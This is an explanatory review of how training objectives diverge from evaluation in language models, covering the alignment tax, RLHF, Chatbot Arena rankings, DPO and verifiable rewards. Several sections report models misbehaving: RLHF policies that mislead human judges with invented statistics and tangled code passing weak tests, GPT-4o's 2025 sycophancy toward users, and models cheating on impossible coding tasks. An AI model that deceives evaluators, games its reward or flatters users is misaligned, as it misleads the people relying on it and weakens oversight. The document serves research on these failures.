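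Strengthening the KL penalty cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the SQuAD and DROP scores. Mixing in ordinary next-word training worked better. The policy trained on eight pieces of GPT-3's training text for every answer it wrote during reinforcement learning. This reduced the drops in score on all the benchmarks and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, though SQuAD, DROP and translation stayed below GPT-3's level. Raters liked the answers about as much as before, so most of the drop in benchmark scores could be avoided without making the answers less appealing to them.

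The benchmarks also covered little of what customers did with the models. Classification and question answering made up about 18 per cent of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 per cent. The team also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of public benchmark tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78 per cent of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79 per cent.

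### Losses in newer models

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax as a difference between two scores:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

Here $\Phi$ is the score on a set of general tests, and the two $\theta$s are the model's parameters before and after safety training. The definition covers any training method, including imitation of written answers, so reinforcement learning is not necessarily the cause of a positive tax.

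Imitation may harm performance on other tasks more than reinforcement learning does. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or solving arithmetic puzzles. They measured the average change in accuracy across the other two tasks plus a mathematics test and two safety tests. Reinforcement learning improved the trained task without noticeable losses elsewhere. Imitation caused much larger losses for a similar gain, and a lower learning rate reduced these losses but also some of the gain.

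Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most of Chen and colleagues' runs. They attribute the protection against forgetting to training on the model's own current answers. Imitation trains a model to produce texts it would rarely write, whereas reinforcement learning changes the probabilities of answers it already produces. Relying on answers the model already produces limited what reinforcement learning could teach translation models, but here it preserves existing abilities. Imitation also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated the training answers from the current model before each pass through the data. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the new and old models, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much the model forgets.

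These results don't rule out harm from RLHF, because Chen and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so their policies had no learned reward model to exploit. Older evidence on learned rewards is less favourable. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues in which scores on factual benchmarks fell steadily as the strength of the RLHF reward increased. It also quotes OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which found that RLHF lowered exam results unless developers actively tried to prevent this. But the 2025 paper also finds that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than their base models, so the loss does not apply equally to every use of what a model knows.

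*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) still found losses when it compared base and post-trained versions of six model families on individual test items, such as choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair. For Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, the base version passed and the post-trained version failed on 14.5 per cent of 121,305 items. The reverse happened on 2.9 per cent, so the tax is 11.6 percentage points. Losses outnumbered gains in all six families, by 5 to 1 for Gemma 4 but only 1.4 to 1 for Qwen 3.5. On most of the lost items, the base model had only a weak preference for the right answer. The comparison covers everything developers did after pretraining, so it can't show how much of the loss came from RLHF.

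*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that instruction training and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, and that developers let this happen because they rarely measure it. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Many benchmarks give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer, so a model scores higher on average by guessing, however unsure it is.

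Training on a reward can also improve results on tests of behaviour that the reward does not cover. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 per cent of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model that received the same amount of ordinary training, it did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and health advice, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on three. In another run, the added conversations all concerned health, yet the model also cheated less on impossible coding tasks. Both models in each comparison had undergone reinforcement learning, so the study does not measure how much worse a model might do with reinforcement learning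 than without it.

### Wrong answers that people approve

A benchmark with known answers at least reveals its losses. When people judge the answers, a policy might raise its score by becoming more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this possibility on two tasks for which they could check correctness independently. (A different Wen led the study of reward-model accuracy described earlier.)

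In the reading task, the policy saw a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The team trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model against a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another against a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model earned reward when its program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. A program counted as correct only if it passed all its tests, which averaged 34 per program.

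The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. For each task, they evaluated the answers that the models gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten, and both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
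|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. With the task-specific reward, the readers' verdicts became less accurate than chance. The last row uses only questions that both models got wrong, so the change there does not simply reflect easier or harder questions after training.

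The trained reading models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the tests the judges wrote. In one case, its program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3 per cent. Only the original model's program failed the judges' tests. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and still made more mistakes.

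As a control, the team trained policies directly on correctness. These policies became more accurate and misled people much less often when wrong, which suggests that the reward caused the problem.

### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the policy could rarely have answered the reading questions correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500. The critics used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86 to 88 per cent no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward a plausible argument but could not check whether the argument was true. In the critics' rerun, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98 per cent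 of the time.

They then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward, but gave both models the full passage, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, so most of the improvement came from giving the models the full passage.

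*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that common training software also shortens inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They add that they hid the passage from the reward model on purpose because people with little time can't check a long article either. Their paper had not explained this choice and had described the set-up as standard practice.

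The critics did not repeat the human study, so its measurements still hold for the policies the team trained. Judges who had the passage but could not have read all of it in three minutes approved far more wrong answers. It's much less certain that a competently built RLHF system would produce such policies. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because the shortened inputs affected only about a third of the problems and the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. But the result comes from ten judges, and the rise in their error rate is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

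### Correcting for length and style

Wen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers because the answers were assertive, flattering or wordy. A reward model trained on such choices will learn to score those traits highly. If developers then evaluate the policy with similar raters, the raters will approve of whatever the policy has learned to exaggerate. Replacing the raters with a language model may not help, because that model may have been trained on similar choices.

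Length-controlled scoring tries to remove one such bias by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma d)\right)}$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the quality scores of the two assistants, $d$ is how much longer A's answer is, in hundreds of words, and $\gamma$ measures how much voters favour extra words. Fitting the formula to many comparisons estimates $\theta_A$, $\theta_B$ and $\gamma$ together. Setting $d$ to zero then predicts which assistant would win if the answers were equally long.

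Suppose A's answer is 200 words longer in three quarters of comparisons, and A wins 65 per cent of these. In the rest, the answers are equally long and A wins half. A's overall win rate is 61 per cent, but the fitted model has $\gamma = 0.31$ and equal quality scores for A and its opponent, so the length-controlled win rate is 50 per cent. The method only works if the difference in length varies between comparisons. If A's answers were always exactly 200 words longer, it could not separate A's quality from the voters' preference for longer answers.

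The correction also treats the whole effect of length as bias. If A's longer answers contained explanations that people needed, A's controlled score would be too low. Similar terms can cover headings, bold type or lists, which a program can count, but flattery and unjustified confidence are much harder to measure.

### Public votes and private tests

Chatbot Arena's votes are used both to train reward models and to rank finished assistants publicly. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million comparisons involving 243 models and argued that the ranking had become easy to game. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, and the paper discloses this connection.

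Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that the site let companies test unreleased versions anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. Even if every version is equally good, some will score too high by chance, so choosing the best score exaggerates quality. With 27 equal versions and a standard error of six points on each score, the highest score would be about 12 points too high on average.

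Arena, the site's operator, replied that private testing inflates a score by only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that new votes on the released model soon remove the error. It said that any company could test as many versions as the site had capacity for, under a policy that had been public since March 2024. It added that a figure of more than 100 points came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

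New votes correct for luck, but not for a version that is better at winning votes and no better at helping people. Arena regards choosing the top-scoring version as a legitimate way to find the best model, which is true only if votes measure what people need. The software developer Simon Willison objected that Arena's first public replies had ignored the incentive to submit dozens of versions and hide the losing scores.

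Access to the data raises a similar issue. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. In their experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent raised its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't establish how human votes would change. That is fair, but the experiment still shows that training on data similar to a test's can double a model's score, and the higher score doesn't establish that the model has improved more widely.

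The two sides' figures for openly available models are closer than they appear. Arena disputed a figure of 8.8 per cent and gave 40.9 per cent instead. The lower figure, which Singh and colleagues give as 8.9 per cent, covers only fully open-source models. Adding their 29.7 per cent for models with public parameters brings the total to 38.6 per cent.

Arena promised to mark a model's score as provisional if its developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The score would stay provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes after release. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, updated in September 2025, limits the ranking to generally available models and provides for a public log of changes to the method.

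None of this shows how good the votes are. Surge AI, a data company, checked 500 of them and disagreed with 52 per cent. It said voters preferred impressive formatting to correct answers. The figure is weak evidence because Surge's own staff made the judgements and the company benefits commercially when people doubt volunteer raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the behavior on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May, it described the training and the decision to release the update in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

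OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The earlier account had mentioned these ratings as part of OpenAI's normal methods, but not that the update had introduced a new reward. The company also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

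Most of the tests before release looked good. Standard evaluations, including those of behaviour, were generally positive, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the update. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to the reward. If users press thumbs-up for agreeable answers, both the training and the trial will favour a model that flatters them.

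Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style and had not explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI went with the users' positive response rather than the testers' concerns, and later called that the wrong decision.

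OpenAI finished the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good, and to give expert testers more weight. It also planned to involve volunteer users earlier and to base feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

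OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no comparison of versions trained with and without the new thumbs ratings signal. The ratings are a plausible cause, but nobody outside the company can say how much they contributed. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes former OpenAI researcher Ryan Lowe, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because its effects are poorly understood.

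### Mismatched objectives or faulty tests?

InstructGPT fits Lambert and Calandra's 2023 definition of objective mismatch because the policy's reward rose while its benchmark scores in later evaluation fell. This mismatch falls under what the 2023 paper called the link between policy and evaluation. OpenAI recovered much of the lost performance without changing the reward. However, the lower translation score did not matter to customers who never needed translation.

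In the study by Wen and colleagues, the reward and the judges' approval rose together, so a developer who used only those judges would have found no mismatch. The mismatch appears when the policy is evaluated on correctness, and the control trained on correctness suggests that the reward was at fault. The hurried judges were also a faulty test, because they had much the same weakness as the reward. The GPT-4o update seems to combine the two faults in the same way, but users in the trial were asked what they liked, and there was no answer key to check their judgments against.

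Choosing among private Arena entries can raise a score by luck, without any change to a model, and that is purely a fault of the test. Training on Arena votes, or selecting versions that please Arena voters, is closer to objective mismatch because it changes which policy people receive. Benchmarks that penalise "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer are faulty tests, and they become faulty objectives when developers train for them.

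The 2023 definition therefore doesn't cover a policy whose reward and evaluation agree because both are wrong in the same way. Whether the definition applies also depends on which evaluation a developer chooses. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between pairs of alignment evaluations across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, so a reward that tracks one evaluation may be a very poor predictor of the others.

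## Likelihood and ranking losses against sampled answers in large language models, 2023 to 2026

Developers still train language models to predict the next token of existing text, then judge them on text the models generate. Ren, Wu and Zhu (2023), in *EMO*, write the two quantities as

$$\text{Training:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\left[\log Q_\theta(x)\right] \qquad\qquad \text{Testing:}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_\theta}\left[f(x)\right]$$

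where $P$ is the distribution of human text, $Q_\theta$ is the model's distribution and $f$ is any score for a finished text. In 2015 that score was usually BLEU or ROUGE. Now it may be a benchmark, a judge's preference or a set of tests for a program. Training averages over human texts and testing averages over the model's own, so the two would differ even with the same score.

Cross-entropy does not depend on which wrong tokens a model favours, so Ren and colleagues add a penalty based on how far each wrong token is in meaning from the right one. Suppose the right word is "glad" and two models each give it a probability of 0.4. One gives the remaining 0.6 to "happy" and the other gives it to "galaxy". Cross-entropy is 0.92 for both. If the penalty rates are 0.1 for "happy" and 0.9 for "galaxy", the added penalties are 0.06 and 0.54. They report an average improvement of 4 points across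 eight language-understanding datasets after briefly fine-tuning existing models on 25,000 sentences with the combined loss.

### How far next-token loss predicts performance

Developers choose between model designs largely by next-token loss on held-out text, which takes little compute to measure and usually falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined earlier experiments on 46 tasks to check how well this loss predicts task performance. Performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks. On the other 28, performance declined, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to predict or showed no trend.

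The results also depended on which held-out text was used to measure loss. The team compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by how well they answered questions in a conversation at a given loss. The RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4 text, and the C4 models looked better when loss was measured on program code. On another task, one set of experiments showed no trend only because its models' losses were so similar.

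Researchers at Apple were more optimistic. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from the amount of computation $C$ used in training:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to each benchmark. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller runs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error on 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

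These results are compatible with the finding about the 46 tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used popular benchmarks, kept the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed in this test, and fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above guessing. This excludes the near-chance scores from which sudden jumps start. Their formula also predicts how accuracy grows with the budget, but not which of two models trained on the same budget is better.

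That choice requires the training data to be the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) rely on what they call the "perplexity-capability correspondence", which they take from a 2025 study by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. According to this correspondence, models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if their size, architecture or training settings differ. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token.) *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives an example from chess. For a fixed amount of computation, the combination of model size and data that best predicted human games was also close to the best for solving chess puzzles.

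### A lower loss but a worse model to fine-tune

The correspondence is less useful if the developer plans to train the model further. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and trained each one to follow instructions. Before this step, versions with more pretraining always did better. Afterwards, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions, and about 2 per cent worse on science questions, than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion.

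To find out why, the team added random noise to the parameters of much smaller models. The same amount of noise damaged a model's predictions more if the model had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a similar effect. Longer pretraining therefore improves a model but also makes it more fragile, and the fragility can eventually outweigh the improvement. Springer and colleagues did not find the decline in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may set in later for larger models.

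The usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining may contribute. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, find that it leaves the model in a "sharper" minimum, where small changes to the parameters raise the loss more, and that this makes the model forget more during fine-tuning. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested keeping the rate constant after a short warm-up. The table shows some of their results for models with 8 billion parameters. Each figure is the difference from the best result on that measure among the schedules that lowered the rate.

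| Learning rate during pretraining | Next-token loss (lower is better) | Benchmarks before fine-tuning | Benchmarks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | +0.127 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| Constant, then a short decline to zero | +0.014 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Straight-line decline to zero | 0.000 | −1.8 | 0.0 |
| Cosine-shaped decline to zero | +0.008 | −2.3 | −0.1 |

The constant rate gave the worst loss but the best fine-tuned model. At one billion parameters, its advantage after fine-tuning was only 0.3 points, which could easily be noise. Even before fine-tuning, loss was a poor guide to how the 8-billion-parameter models ranked on benchmarks, since the straight-line decline had the lowest loss but scored a point below the constant rate. Because all these models learned from the same data, the result is evidence against a strict correspondence between perplexity and capability, but a one-point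 difference on an average of seven benchmarks is limited evidence.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a similar conflict over weight decay, a setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In four of five groups of models, the value that gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks was higher than the value that gave the lowest pretraining loss. For one model with a billion parameters, for example, 0.1 gave the lowest loss and 0.3 gave the best fine-tuned results. In the largest models, with 4 billion parameters, 1.0 was best on both measures. Where the two measures conflict, a developer would have to fine-tune several candidate models before choosing one.

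### One attempt against many

The number of attempts a model gets can also change which model is better. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Consider a test with two problems. Model A always solves one and never solves the other, while model B solves each with probability 0.4.

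| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

A is better on a single attempt, but B overtakes it at two. Extra attempts don't help A because it has no chance of solving its second problem.

Fine-tuning can push a model from B's pattern towards A's. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The model learned to give answers without showing its reasoning. They tested it on 500 other problems after each pass through the training data.

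| Passes through the data | 1 attempt (%) | 16 attempts (%) | 256 attempts (%) | About 4,000 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

As training continued, single-attempt accuracy rose by two thirds, but the success rate over 256 attempts fell by about a third. The team attributes the fall to overconfidence. The model gave increasing probability to its most likely answer, which was usually wrong, so extra attempts often repeated the same mistake. Easy training problems contributed most. By the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones was reducing success over many attempts.

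Chen, Raventós and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as the same as maximising success on a single attempt. The two have the same optimum, but they can rank imperfect models differently. If each problem in the two-problem test has one correct answer, B's average cross-entropy is 0.92 and A's is infinite, because A gives one correct answer zero probability. Cross-entropy on the test problems would therefore have favoured B. The harm in the experiment came from lowering the loss on the training problems until the model became overconfident on new ones.

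Their remedy is to train for the number of attempts, $N$, that the model will get:

$$L = -\log\left(1 - (1-p)^N\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct answer. With $N = 8$, this loss pushes a problem that the model already solves 40 per cent of the time only 9 per cent as hard as cross-entropy does. It pushes a problem with a 1 per cent success rate 97 per cent as hard. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model would otherwise miss. The method gave better results than cross-entropy on competition mathematics and formal theorem proving.

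Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, explain why a better average loss need not mean more success over many attempts. They define a model's coverage profile as

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the distribution of answers in the data and $\hat\pi$ is the model's. The formula gives the share of answers whose probability the model underestimates by a factor of $N$ or more, so lower is better. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\hat\pi$. Suppose one model gives every good answer 37 per cent of its probability in the data, while another gives nine tenths of them the right probability but underestimates the last tenth by a factor of 22,000. Both have a KL divergence of 1, but with $N = 8$ the first has a coverage profile of 0 and the second has 0.1, which is the tenth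 of good answers that the second model will almost never produce in eight attempts.

In an experiment on finding paths through graphs, the KL divergence improved throughout training while coverage sometimes got worse. But Chen, Huang and colleagues also prove that next-token training tends to improve coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as the amount of data grows. For long answers, small errors at each token add up to a large KL divergence even when coverage is good.

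Coverage also matters for reinforcement learning, which can only reinforce answers that the model produces. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared ways to predict how well a model will perform after reinforcement learning. High scores after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, were often misleading. Loss on held-out reasoning examples and success over many attempts predicted the final result better. The experiments covered only mathematical reasoning.

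### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) brings the same mismatch into preference training, because it learns from a fixed set of written answers instead of answers sampled during training. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023, began with the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\text{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

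Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, called the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy for a given reward multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

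$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The pairwise loss for reward models depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer, $y_l$ for the rejected one and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, we get the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

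The reward model and the policy are now the same network. An answer's reward is how much the policy has raised or lowered that answer's probability. However, the loss constrains only the difference between two ratios. An example with $\beta = 1$ shows how much the ratios themselves can still vary.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before training | 0.010 | 0.100 | 0.890 |
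| Probability after training | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.976 |

The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.18, but the rejected answer is still twice as likely as the chosen one, and the chosen answer is less likely than before. Probability has moved from both to answers that no rater compared, and the loss is the same whether those answers are good or bad.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured how often trained models give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. On most common preference datasets, models trained with DPO or RLHF did so less than 60 per cent of the time. For Zephyr-7B, a DPO model, the figure on one dataset was 42 per cent, or 54 per cent after adjusting for length. This is partly because raters often choose the longer answer, and longer texts have lower probabilities.

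The loss itself allows much better rankings. If it reached its optimum, the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one would change by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $a$ is the share of raters who prefer the chosen answer. With three raters in four in favour and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 59,000, enough to reverse most wrong rankings. For Zephyr-7B, Chen, Malladi and colleagues put the ideal accuracy at 90 to 100 per cent without the length adjustment, depending on $\beta$. Actual training stops far short of that optimum. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO, it had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the initially wrong rankings by the time its validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement in the loss came from widening the gap on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

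A low ranking accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that DPO has failed, because the loss measures improvement relative to the reference model and falls when a wrong ranking moves closer to the right one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, but they point out that users receive samples from the policy itself, however its probabilities compare with the reference model's.

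They also compared ranking accuracy with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's own answers. Both measures rose early in training. As the model moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept falling, but GPT-4 preferred the model's answers less often. The experiment used one dataset and an automatic judge. The paper also cites several earlier studies in which DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected answers in a pair.

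*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) calls this conflict the "reward-generation gap", a discrepancy between the training objective of DPO and similar methods and the way a model writes, one token after another. The first tokens of an answer influence everything that follows, but the reward doesn't reflect their importance. The proposed remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. It raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, by up to 11.8 points. Cutting the answers also removes length differences within each pair, so the gain may not come entirely from the greater emphasis on early tokens.

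SimPO, a variant of DPO, changes the reward instead. According to *ConfPO* (2025), DPO sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, which tends to give longer answers lower totals. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model, which brings the training score closer to the probabilities used to generate answers. SimPO still learns from a fixed set of comparisons.

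### Rewards from automatic checkers

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the learned reward model with a program that gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3. The language model trains on its own sampled answers and receives a score for the complete result, so RLVR avoids both problems that Ranzato's team raised in 2015.

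However, the reward covers only what the checker tests. A program that fails on 5 per cent of possible inputs will pass ten randomly chosen tests 60 per cent of the time and 34 tests 17 per cent of the time, and when it does, it earns the same reward as a correct program. In mathematics, a checker that compares final answers accepts a right answer reached by faulty reasoning. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* adds that fixed rules don't extend well to complex tasks, many of which have no single result to compare.

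RLVR also usually rewards each attempt separately, so it can favour model A over model B. If training turned B into A, the average reward would rise from 0.4 to 0.5, but success within eight attempts would fall from 0.98 to 0.50. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern on several mathematics benchmarks. RLVR-trained models beat their base models when each had a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds.

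One explanation is that the model often produces no correct answers to the hardest problems during training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes how the model samples a group of answers to each problem and learns from the correct ones. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight will contain no correct answer 92 per cent of the time, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. Meanwhile, training keeps strengthening the model's usual approach to easier problems.

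Researchers disagree about whether this means RLVR teaches nothing new. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) concludes that current RLVR mainly preserves the range of problems the base model can already solve. It also cites a competing view that the pattern appears only in specialised fields where the base model was already well trained, and that RLVR can add much more elsewhere.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues against checking only the final answer, because a base model given many attempts may reach the right one by bad reasoning or luck. The paper counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that RLVR helps by this measure at every number of attempts.

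Lucky guesses are a serious concern when $k$ is very large. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that guesses at random has a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once in 1,000 attempts. In 100 attempts the chance is under 10 per cent, so random guessing is unlikely to explain why a base model catches up after a few dozen attempts, though partly correct reasoning might. The stricter measure is also imperfect, because judging a chain of reasoning is harder than comparing two numbers and the result depends on the judge.

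Two papers from 2026 suggest that the training set-up matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied reinforcement learning to models that had not finished pretraining and improved their success on GSM8K, both on one attempt and within 32. This is direct evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent, but 32 attempts is at the low end of the range where base models had caught up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that ordinary RLVR needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum, to get a useful signal from problems the model can't yet solve. It counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that the base model fails with the same large number of attempts.

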